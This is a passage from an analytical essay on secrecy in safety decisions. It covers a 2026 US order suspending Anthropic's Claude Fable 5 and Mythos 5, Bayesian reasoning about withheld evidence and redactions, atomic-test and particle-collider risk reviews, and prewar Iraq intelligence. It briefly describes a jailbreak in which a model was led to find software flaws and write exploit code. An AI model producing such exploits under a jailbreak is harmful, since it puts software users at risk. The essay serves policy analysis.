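Officials can also use secret evidence to stop an activity. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model: Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of trusted partners. Three days later the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed a letter about them. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own employees, access to the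 models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. The public knew even less, since the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

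The controls lasted 18 days. In its June account, Anthropic traced them to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also refuses more harmless requests. Anthropic is an interested party, and the government may have had other evidence, but if Anthropic's account is accurate, the secret evidence was a weak justification for the controls.

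Stopping on secret grounds still needs less justification than proceeding on them. If the government was wrong, people went without two AI models for less than three weeks, but if a developer wrongly decides that a model is safe, the harm may be irreversible. People exposed to the risk could reasonably agree to let officials stop an activity on weaker evidence than they would demand for continuing it, and to wait a while for the reasons.

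This holds only when stopping is the safer course. A government that invades a country to stop a weapons programme, as the United States and Britain said they were doing in Iraq, imposes a grave risk and owes the full justification. The harm from stopping also grows with time. A permanent ban on a model that could have helped find new medicines might lead to many deaths, though nobody could identify the victims.

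A power to stop things in secret does not always serve safety either. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that some observers saw the order as further punishment for Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's contract terms earlier in the year. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the motive was a vendetta or extreme caution about national security.

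The order also fits Mokrosinska's account of sliding thresholds fairly well. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The section that set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Lutnick's letter then imposed a licence requirement by other means. Just Security thought the most likely legal basis was a law that lets the Commerce Department privately tell companies they need a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Officials had mostly used that law for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and finding software bugs is quite different from both those exports and weapons of mass destruction.

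Necessity could have justified a little of the secrecy. The jailbreak was a security weakness, so there was a reason to keep the technique from the public until Anthropic had blocked it. There was no such reason to hide the legal basis, and certainly none to withhold details from Anthropic, the only party that could fix the weakness. A better procedure would have been to give Anthropic the evidence at once, publish the order and its general grounds, and set a date for releasing the rest.

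Anthropic wanted something similar. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Liam Byrne could have cited the same standard to Anthropic in December, since it is at least as sensible to ask this of a company that wants to continue as of someone who wants to stop a model.

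## How much a safety conclusion tells outsiders when its evidence is withheld

The four views differ partly over whether outsiders have any reason to believe a developer that announces a low risk but withholds its evidence. Outsiders usually have some reason, and its strength depends on how likely the developer would be to make the same announcement if the risk were high.

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a belief in light of evidence. It combines how likely people thought a claim was before they saw the evidence with how likely that evidence would be if the claim were true or false. Evidence that is equally likely either way should not change the belief, so outsiders learn nothing about a system's safety from a developer that calls every system safe.

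Suppose outsiders think that 10 percent of AI systems of a certain kind are unsafe. The developer calls a system safe 95 percent of the time when it is safe, and 60 percent of the time when it is not. Out of 1,000 such systems, 900 are safe, and the developer calls 855 of them safe. It also calls 60 of the 100 unsafe systems safe. Of the 915 systems the developer calls safe, then, 60 are unsafe. Hearing that a system is safe should lower an outsider's estimate of the chance that it is unsafe from 10 percent to about 6.6 percent.

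A developer can mistakenly call 60 percent of unsafe systems safe without lying. Its tests may be too easy, or its managers may interpret borderline results too favorably. If better checking cut that rate to 10 percent, 10 of the 865 systems it called safe would be dangerous, or about 1.2 percent. An outsider hears "safe" in both cases, and would have to know about the better checking to give the conclusion more weight.

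A 1.2 percent chance of catastrophe is still large. To lower their estimate from 10 percent to 1 in 10,000 on the developer's word alone, outsiders would need to know that the developer calls fewer than 1 in 1,000 unsafe systems safe. Such a low error rate is hard to believe for any test, if only because a mistake in the calculation may be more likely.

People also start with different estimates of the danger. Someone who initially put the chance of danger at 50 percent would still put it at about 39 percent after hearing the less careful developer's announcement, and at nearly 10 percent after hearing the more careful one's. The announcement lowers the estimates of worried and relaxed people alike, but they can't tell from it whose initial estimate was better, though they might be able to tell from the test records.

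### When silence is bad news

Outsiders can also learn something from a developer's choice to withhold evidence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with a closed box that can hold 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and cannot lie about it, but may say as little as he likes. If he says nothing, a buyer can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", the buyer can conclude that there are exactly six. Buyers assume the worst that the seller's statement allows, so he does best by telling them the exact number.

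Economists call this unravelling. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives an example in which students' grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and at first only students above 3.8 reveal theirs. The silent students then average 2.9, so any of them above 2.9 would look better by revealing their grades. Once they do, the average of those still silent drops to 2.45, which gives more students a reason to reveal theirs. This continues until the only silent students are those at the very bottom, who have nothing to gain by revealing their grades.

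In *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), a salesman chooses which facts about a product to report, and the buyer responds with what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism". A public that reasoned like this buyer would assume that any result a developer could have published for free but withheld was the worst one consistent with the rest of the report. Developers with good results would then publish them without being legally required to. Grossman drew that conclusion about disclosure laws only for cases where disclosure costs nothing, and he warned readers to treat it "with extreme caution".

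The argument also requires the buyer to know what the seller knows. Milgrom pointed out that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know," but nobody outside an AI company can verify such a statement from the company.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no more favourable than the worst he heard. Similarly, if a developer ran 40 comparable tests and its summary describes four, a reader should assume that the other 36 went no better than the least reassuring of the four. A reader who thinks the developer ran only four tests won't make this inference.

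### Innocent reasons for silence

Disclosure often harms a developer, and Smith explains a 1983 model by the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia that allows for this. Suppose that developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that publishing a score harms a developer as much as losing 10 points. Developers who scored above 20 will still publish, because outsiders would otherwise group them with the lowest scorers. Those who stay silent will have an average score of 10. Silence is therefore still a bad sign when the harm is moderate, because developers with good results would publish anyway. If the harm rose to 50 points, nobody would publish and outsiders could infer nothing from silence.

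Even a developer with excellent results would withhold a protocol for growing a virus, so readers can infer nothing from its absence. But they may reasonably wonder why a developer left out the number of volunteers who succeeded with a model's help.

Sometimes the silent party has nothing to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect their firm's future earnings. In the best-known version of his answer, as Smith presents it, investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news, and a manager with no news cannot prove that he has none. Managers with bad news can therefore stay silent and pass as uninformed. If half of the developers in the last example had never run the test, and publication were free, those who scored below about 41 would stay silent. People would expect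 a silent developer to have a score of about 41, not far below the overall average of 50.

Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2" had not gone through the full set of pre-release tests, so a missing result for that model might mean only that the test was never run. Pozen's remedy for deep secrets would suggest publishing a list of completed tests. Outsiders would then know that a listed test with no published result had been run, which is a good argument for second-order publicity.

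Competition is another excuse for withholding evidence. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has verified evidence that its system is dangerous. If it issues a warning, outsiders can patch their software, but a rival may infer that the laboratory has made progress and speed up its own research. The laboratories furthest ahead lose most from this, so they withhold warnings more often. An outsider who hears no warning may therefore be dealing with a harmless system or with a dangerous one whose developer has a large lead. Ding's result is theoretical, and he concedes that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview changed OpenAI's release schedule.

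### How suspicious a redaction should look

Suppose that 10 percent of the passages in a risk report contain damaging evidence, meaning evidence that would undermine the report's conclusion. The developer always redacts these. It also redacts some fraction *r* of the harmless passages, for instance to protect trade secrets. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a redacted passage is damaging is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9*r*)

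The numerator is the share of all passages that are damaging, and the denominator is the share that the developer redacts for any reason.

| Share of harmless passages redacted (*r*) | Redacted passages per 1,000 | Chance that a redacted passage is damaging |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 damaging, 0 harmless | 100% |
| 0.1 | 100 damaging, 90 harmless | 53% |
| 0.5 | 100 damaging, 450 harmless | 18% |
| 1 | 100 damaging, 900 harmless | 10% |

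If a developer never redacts harmless material, every redaction reveals that the withheld passage is harmful. Redacting everything reveals nothing and leaves the reader's initial estimate at 10 percent. A developer with something to hide therefore has a reason to redact harmless passages as cover. A rule that allows redaction only on narrow grounds makes that harder, but it also casts more suspicion on an honest developer that withholds a transcript that is reassuring but dangerous to publish. That developer needs another way to show that it is not hiding bad evidence, such as review by an inspector.

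The assumption that developers always redact damaging evidence is deliberately harsh, though Charnock and colleagues expect developers to be reluctant to disclose stress tests that reveal weak safeguards. If a developer redacted damaging and harmless passages at the same rate, the chance would stay at 10 percent, whatever the rate. Developers would roughly achieve this if they followed Dario Amodei's proposal not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Redaction rules based on public safety might not achieve it, at least for biological tests, because they favour cutting the most alarming results.

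Nobody outside the companies can measure *r* for risk reports, but in *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute measured something similar for changes to developers' published safety frameworks. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions and compared the changes with each developer's own account of them. The accounts omitted or only partly described 64 percent of the material changes. The figure was about 70 percent for changes that weakened a commitment and about 52 percent for changes that strengthened one.

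Developers were thus less likely to announce bad news, but they also left out much of the good news. About 75 percent of all the changes weakened or removed a commitment. On these figures, learning that a change was unannounced would raise that probability only to about 80 percent. Some omissions may occur simply because the people who write the summaries don't know about every edit. The estimates depend on Zhu's judgement and on an AI system that did the first round of coding, and a more lenient count puts the unannounced share at 30 percent. They also concern promises rather than test results, which a developer may have stronger reasons to hide.

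### Whether people notice what is missing

Unravelling works only if people are suspicious enough. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in an experiment with a simple two-player game. A sender had private information and could disclose or withhold it, and a receiver then acted on whatever the sender disclosed. The study also recorded the players' beliefs, to compare them with what the other side did.

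Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were "insufficiently skeptical" about what they had not seen, unless they got repeated feedback. The senders seem to have understood this, since their beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and strongly related to how much the senders withheld.

Receivers who treat silence leniently encourage senders to withhold. Suppose a sender sees a number from 1 to 5 and earns more when the receiver guesses high. If senders hide ones and twos equally often, the best guess after silence is 1.5, so a sender with a two would do better to reveal it. But if receivers guess 2.5 after silence, that sender gains by hiding the number. *The Dog that Did Not Bark* applies similar reasoning to the stock market. When share prices react too little to a company's silence, the company faces less pressure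 to disclose, and discloses less.

This weakens the hope that public suspicion will force AI companies to be open. The receivers in the experiment needed repeated feedback, and the public rarely finds out what a redaction hid. A reader who treats every redaction as neutral will put the chance of damaging evidence at 10 percent when it is 18 percent, or 53 percent if the developer seldom redacts harmless material. But people may trust a large AI company less than another player in an experiment, and some will see every redaction as a cover-up. Readers can more easily correct either mistake if the developer reports how much it redacted and on what grounds.

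### When a bare conclusion deserves belief

A good track record can make a speaker credible, but it has to include cases where the truth was unwelcome. Both the careful and the careless developer in the first example correctly called 95 percent of safe systems safe, so outsiders cannot tell them apart by their record with safe systems. A long run of safe verdicts is, if anything, slightly worrying. The careless developer would call ten systems in a row safe about 41 percent of the time, and the careful one only about 23 percent of the time, because it catches more of the dangerous ones.

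Outsiders would learn much more if they knew, for 20 systems that turned out to have serious faults, how many of those faults the developer had reported beforehand. Such a record is possible for software flaws and minor incidents, which are often discovered later. Charnock and colleagues suggest a standard rating system for comparing assessments across developers and over time, which would make records easier to compile. Nobody can compile such a record for catastrophes, and a developer that predicts minor faults well may still fail to predict a rare disaster.

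An admission against the speaker's own interest is usually more credible than a reassurance. Suppose the careless developer calls every system either safe or unsafe. It will call 40 dangerous systems and 45 safe ones unsafe, so hearing that a system is unsafe raises the chance that it is dangerous from 10 percent to 47 percent. If reluctance to harm its own business cut the false alarms from 45 to 9, that chance would be 82 percent. Admissions also lend some weight to later reassurances, since they show that the developer does not call everything safe. Smith notes that managers who disclose bad news may earn a reputation for being forthcoming.

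Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether an admission is against the speaker's interest. When Anthropic announced in April that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing", as Ding recounts. A company that calls its model dangerous also advertises that the model is powerful. Admitting that a safeguard failed, or that an earlier estimate was too low, is much less useful as advertising. Anthropic made the second kind of admission in August, when it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment. That deserves some credit, although the admission would have been more persuasive if it had hurt the company more.

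Grossman's other remedy was a warranty. A seller who cannot prove that a car is well built can promise to pay if it breaks down, which would be expensive for a seller of bad cars. No company can compensate the world for a catastrophe, but a developer could post a large sum that it would lose if an auditor later found that its hidden records contradicted its report. California's penalties are too small to have the same effect.

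None of this gives outsiders what the strict view requires. They may have good reason to believe a conclusion and still be unable to examine it, just as a patient may trust a surgeon without being able to judge the operation. But the strict view would go too far if it meant that a conclusion is worthless whenever its evidence is withheld.

The arithmetic is most useful for judging trusted inspectors. Suppose an inspector, like the developer, calls 95 percent of safe systems safe, and wrongly passes only 20 percent of unsafe ones, whether or not the developer has spotted the danger. If she agrees with the careless developer that a system is safe, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 6.6 percent to about 1.5 percent, even though the public still sees no evidence. But if she reads only the files that the developer selected and repeats all its mistakes, the chance stays at 6.6 percent.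 To judge how much weight to give her conclusion, the public needs to know what evidence she saw and who selected it.

The necessity argument gets the least support. A compelling reason for secrecy removes the suspicion that the developer is hiding bad news, because the developer would have withheld the evidence whatever it showed. For the same reason, the secrecy is not evidence that the system is safe. An outsider who thought the chance of danger was 10 percent before learning that the evidence had to stay secret should still think so afterwards, and needs some other reason to believe that the system is safe.

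## Whether outside checking finds errors that insiders miss: atomic bomb tests and particle colliders

Outside experts make people safer only if they catch mistakes that insiders missed. Two cases from physics provide some evidence about how often that happens. In the 1940s and 1950s, physicists calculated in secret what nuclear explosions would do, and in 1999 they began to argue in public about whether particle colliders could destroy the Earth.

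### Igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss atomic bombs. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what an explosion would do to the air. An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. The heat might cause fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. Air is mostly nitrogen, and if fusing nitrogen released enough heat to make the nitrogen around it fuse too, the reaction could spread around the world.

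J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed enough to take a train to see his superior, Arthur Compton, at a lake in Michigan. Compton later recalled that the two men thought they needed more experiments to be sure (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*).

Meanwhile Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, did some calculations. In a 1991 interview published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalled finding the reaction "incredibly unlikely". Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. Teller later gave the problem to Emil Konopinski at Los Alamos, who worked it out in much more detail. By the first atomic test, Trinity, in July 1945, Bethe was more worried that the bomb would fizzle. Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would burn.

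Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report, LA-602, in August 1946, a year after the test. They compared the energy that hot air would gain from nitrogen fusion with the energy it would lose. Hot electrons give off X-rays, which mostly pass through the surrounding air without heating it. If the losses always exceed the gains, the reaction dies out.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated the danger. They assumed that two nuclei reacted whenever they collided, and that every reaction released as much energy as it could. Even then, the air lost energy faster than it gained it. They called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. It fell as the temperature rose, and was only about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees. That is a thin margin for a risk to the whole world, but a nuclear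 explosion heats the air to only a few million degrees, where fusion is far rarer. The physicists still mentioned a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way. They wanted further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

Some of that support came in the early 1950s, when physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used a new accelerator to measure how often nitrogen nuclei fuse. They found that the nuclei fuse less often than LA-602 had assumed. According to Wiescher and Langanke, nobody told the experimenters directly why the measurements were wanted.

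Few outsiders could examine the argument, but at least one objected. Percy Bridgman, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on high pressures, wrote to Bethe in March 1946, before an underwater test. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but wrote that to an outsider the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak". He also feared that the public would turn against science if it learned that scientists had relied on flimsy evidence.

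### Compton's "three in a million"

The public learned the conclusion long before the calculations. *Time* reported that Bethe had assured a Senate committee that bombs were "extremely unlikely" to ignite the air or the sea. Then, in 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck wrote about the danger in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, she reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth were more than about three in a million, and that "calculation proved the figures slightly less". On her account, three in a million was mainly the highest risk Compton would accept, though people often repeat it as the calculated risk.

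Probably no one calculated such a figure. LA-602 contains no probability, and Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any meaningful calculation would have produced one. In 2000 he asked Bethe, who suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". Bethe also maintained that Buck had misunderstood Compton, that Compton had never seen the calculations, and that ignition was "simply impossible". Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* raises doubts about Buck's interview with Compton, because many of the quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

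Kent still thinks Compton probably said it. As far as he knows, Compton never corrected the article, although it made him look as if he had gambled with humanity's future. If Compton did hold that view, he was willing to accept a considerable risk on other people's behalf. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to roughly 7,000 deaths on average.

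LA-602 gave no such figure, but the public could not check this until the report was declassified, in 1973 according to Nautilus or in 1979 according to Wiescher and Langanke. When Kent was writing, Los Alamos had again withdrawn the report from public access. He assumed this was because of security concerns after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, revived the figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He was wrong about the danger, and Bethe bluntly told him so. But Dudley had also asked for someone to redo the calculations on a modern computer, and his request seems to have had some effect. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, published a much fuller analysis. They found that igniting the oceans would require both a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons and seawater with about 20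 times its actual amount of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The bomb's designers had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, but the actual yield was 15 megatons. Accounts of the prediction vary, and Nuclear Museum's *Castle Bravo* (2017) describes the explosion as more than two and a half times greater than expected.

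The designers misjudged the fuel, which contained two forms of lithium. They expected neutrons from the explosion to turn lithium-6 into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses very energetically, but they neglected lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium. The neutrons turned lithium-7 into tritium too, according to The National Interest's *America's Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People Who Helped Build*.

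About five hours later, radioactive powder began to fall on Rongelap Atoll. Many people there thought it was snow, and played in it and ate it. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, an estimated 665 Marshall Islanders were overexposed to radiation. The fallout also reached American servicemen and the 23 crew of the Japanese fishing boat *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, one of whom died. The US National Cancer Institute later estimated that fallout from American tests might account for 55 percent of cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and nearby Ailinginae, according to the National Security Archive. The Rongelap community went home in 1957 but left again in 1985 because the atoll was still contaminated.

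The accident gave the public its first real look at the hydrogen bomb programme, according to Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation*. The public outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but this outside pressure came too late to protect the people of Rongelap.

It is hard to say whether outside physicists would have caught the mistake. They might have made the same assumption about lithium-7, and the United States had an obvious reason to hide the design from the Soviet Union. But Los Alamos could have asked another laboratory to measure what fast neutrons do to lithium-7 without revealing the design or explaining the request, much as the Oak Ridge physicists measured nitrogen. The difficulty was realising that the question mattered. A reviewer with security clearance who had not worked on the design might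 have realised this by checking the ingredients one at a time, which is an argument for inspection rather than publication.

### Two colliders

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. That July, a letter in *Scientific American* raised the possibility that the collider could make a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed this in a reply, but he mentioned another hypothetical danger, the strangelet. Although he called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", the press became more interested, as Johnson recounts in *The Black Hole Case* (2009). The laboratory's director then picked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the risks, according to Johnson's *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016).

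A strangelet is a small lump of matter that contains strange quarks, which ordinary matter lacks. Nobody has found a strangelet. A stable one with a negative charge could attract ordinary nuclei, absorb them and keep growing until it had converted the whole planet into strange matter.

Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, argued that this could happen only if four unlikely conditions all held. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, and small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm. The collider would have to be able to make such lumps, and the lumps would have to be negatively charged.

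The reviewers also used the Moon as evidence. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting it for billions of years. The reviewers estimated that iron nuclei in cosmic rays have collided with iron on the Moon's surface about 10^28 times, yet the Moon has not turned into strange matter.

Three other physicists, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, estimated the risk from how often stars explode. If collisions in space made dangerous strangelets, some would end up inside stars and blow them up, but astronomers see few such explosions. They concluded that the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million. De Rújula led a panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, and Johnson thinks CERN might have benefited from a delay at Brookhaven. But CERN was planning similar experiments, so its physicists had reasons both to overstate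 and to understate the risk.

Both papers were public, and Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, read them closely. The reviewers had originally written that even a limit on the risk as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". With 6 billion people alive, that limit still allows for 600,000 deaths on average. The limit from exploding stars, 2 in 100 million per ten-year run, allows for 120. The physicists who derived it had called RHIC safe to run for 500 million years, but that is 50 million ten-year runs, which at that limit allows for one expected catastrophe.

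Kent stressed that these were upper limits and that the true risk might well be zero. But he thought nobody would approve a collider that was certain to kill 120 people, so a limit that allowed for that many deaths could not by itself show that the collider was safe.

The reviewers rewrote their paper after Kent's criticism. They improved their calculations, which tightened the limits tenfold, and withdrew the reassuring descriptions. They also accepted that some pessimistic assumptions about strangelets could defeat the limits, and declined to decide what level of risk was acceptable. They still concluded from the theoretical arguments that the collider was safe. Kent considered the revision scientifically adequate, but was troubled by what happened outside the journals. He understood that the US government had authorised the experiments partly because of the original paper. As far as he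 knew, Brookhaven never asked for a new authorisation, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the unrevised version.

Kent made a mistake too, accidentally doubling the reviewers' most pessimistic limit. Johnson queried the numbers, and Kent published a correction in 2015.

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out another flaw only in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because if planets were often destroyed, the only people left to think about it would be on the lucky ones. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using the age of the Earth and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, a tighter limit than the one from exploding stars.

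CERN's far more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) revived the question of black holes. The Brookhaven reviewers had dismissed them because gravity between particles is so weak. But in some speculative theories space has extra dimensions, which could make gravity much stronger at very short distances. The standard answer was that a tiny black hole would evaporate almost at once, as Stephen Hawking had predicted, although nobody had observed this.

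*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) supplemented Hawking's argument with evidence from cosmic rays, estimating that they had already performed the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth. The comparison is imperfect because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might pass through the planet, whereas a collider could make a slow one that stayed. Physicists had examined this difference in detail since CERN's previous safety review in 2003. They pointed to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast black holes. If dangerous black holes formed there, these stars would not last nearly as long as they do.

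Four of the five authors worked at CERN, so readers could reasonably discount their reassurance. But readers could also check the argument themselves.

### When the safety argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how much the possibility of such mistakes should matter. A calculated risk is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then

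P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The bar means "given that". The first term is the risk from cases where the argument is sound, and the second is the risk from cases where it is flawed.

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, but if it is flawed, the risk is one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound contributes just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. The total is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

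Assuming that one in a thousand arguments fails is not especially harsh. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. If each of the roughly 30 steps in the exploding-star argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed. Because arguments can fail this often, nobody should take the very smallest risk estimates literally. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Johnson notes that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the LHC review, spoke of probabilities below 10^-40.

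Ord and colleagues distinguish between errors in the theory, the model and the calculations. They treat Castle Bravo as a failure of the model because the designers understood the physics but left out a reaction, an error that checking the arithmetic would not have caught.

The risk if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. If a safety argument fails, people have to fall back on whatever else they know, and the failure is not itself evidence of danger. They would still have no evidence that strangelets exist, for instance. If the risk given a flawed argument were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total in the example would be only about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that few people have any idea what this number should be. They thought CERN needed to do more work on it before relying on its safety report.

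A second, independent argument can reduce the risk just as much. If each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total again comes to about two in a billion. The safety case for the LHC was built roughly this way. Black holes should evaporate. Any that did not should be charged and therefore stop inside the Earth or the Sun, and dense stars show that even neutral ones are harmless.

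But arguments, and the people who check them, are often less independent than they look. Several physicists who had all overlooked lithium-7 could have checked one another's work without finding the error. Ord and colleagues therefore recommend having other people replicate the results and setting up a red team to argue that the danger is real. Kent had also called for a devil's advocate in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000). Insiders can replicate results and run a red team themselves, but they need someone who does not share their assumptions.

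When the argument is secret, outsiders can neither replicate it nor add an independent one that they know covers its weak points.

### How much these cases show

The insiders' best defence is that they were right about the atmosphere. They also checked each other's work. Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's original estimate, and Konopinski redid it. Later experiments confirmed that LA-602's analysis had been cautious. The insiders had good reason to take care, since they and their families would have died with everyone else. Public discussion, by contrast, produced a dubious figure and Dudley's false alarm. Even if the wartime secrecy was unnecessary, it does not seem to have made the answer worse.

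Castle Bravo weakens this defence, though the comparison with LA-602 is not entirely fair. LA-602 was meant to rule out a disaster, so it assumed the worst about anything not yet measured. Bravo's designers were trying to predict a yield. If they had assumed the worst about lithium-7, they would probably have expected a bigger explosion and might have cleared a wider area. The difference in method may have mattered more than the secrecy, which was much the same in both cases.

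Outside critics found that physicists had overstated what their evidence showed and had neglected a bias in it, but not that either collider was dangerous. The colliders have run for years without causing a disaster, although by Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning, that is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The critics' main achievement was to make the stated grounds for safety more accurate, which is very useful to people who must decide whether to accept a risk, though less useful than discovering a danger in time.

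A handful of cases cannot show how often secret reviews fail compared with open ones. People remember Castle Bravo because it went wrong, and the secret calculations that turned out well are mostly forgotten. A fair test would compare secret and open reviews of equally difficult questions, but it would be hard to find enough comparable reviews.

Physics may also be a poor guide to other fields. Nuclear physicists could calculate the energy that nitrogen fusion would release and measure how often nitrogen fused, but nobody can yet quantify an AI model's chance of causing a catastrophe in the same way. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that this is a difference of degree. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either, and people who cannot avoid a choice have to work with imprecise and disputed expert judgements.

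In a field with weaker theories, arguments probably fail more often, so outside checkers should have more errors to find, though they may also find it harder to prove that something is an error. Correcting for a possible flaw in the argument usually raises the estimate by a smaller factor, because the stated risks are larger. Suppose an AI developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, but its argument has a 5 percent chance of being flawed, in which case the risk would be 2 percent. The total risk is then about 1 in 500, twice the developer's figure, whereas the correction in the one-in-a-billion example multiplied the risk by a thousand. But the added risk, roughly 1 in 1,000, is far larger than any risk at issue in the dispute over the colliders.

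## Whether the public is told what the secret evidence says: intelligence before the wars in Iraq and Ukraine

Even when a secret assessment is sound, officials can overstate its certainty when they announce its conclusion. Outsiders can rarely detect this, because they would need to compare the public version with the secret one. The Iraq war is an exception. The United States, Britain and their allies invaded in March 2003 on the ground that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons and reviving a nuclear programme. They found no significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons. Official inquiries then published enough of the secret assessments for anyone to compare the two versions.

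### The American estimate

A National Intelligence Estimate is a joint judgement by the US intelligence agencies. In September 2002, while Washington debated military action, several senators noticed that the agencies had not written one on Iraq's weapons and asked for one. Estimates normally take months, but officials finished this one in about three weeks, on 1 October. They did not show the draft to outside experts, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). One of the officials in charge told the committee that outside experts would have been an "amen chorus" because none of them had different views.

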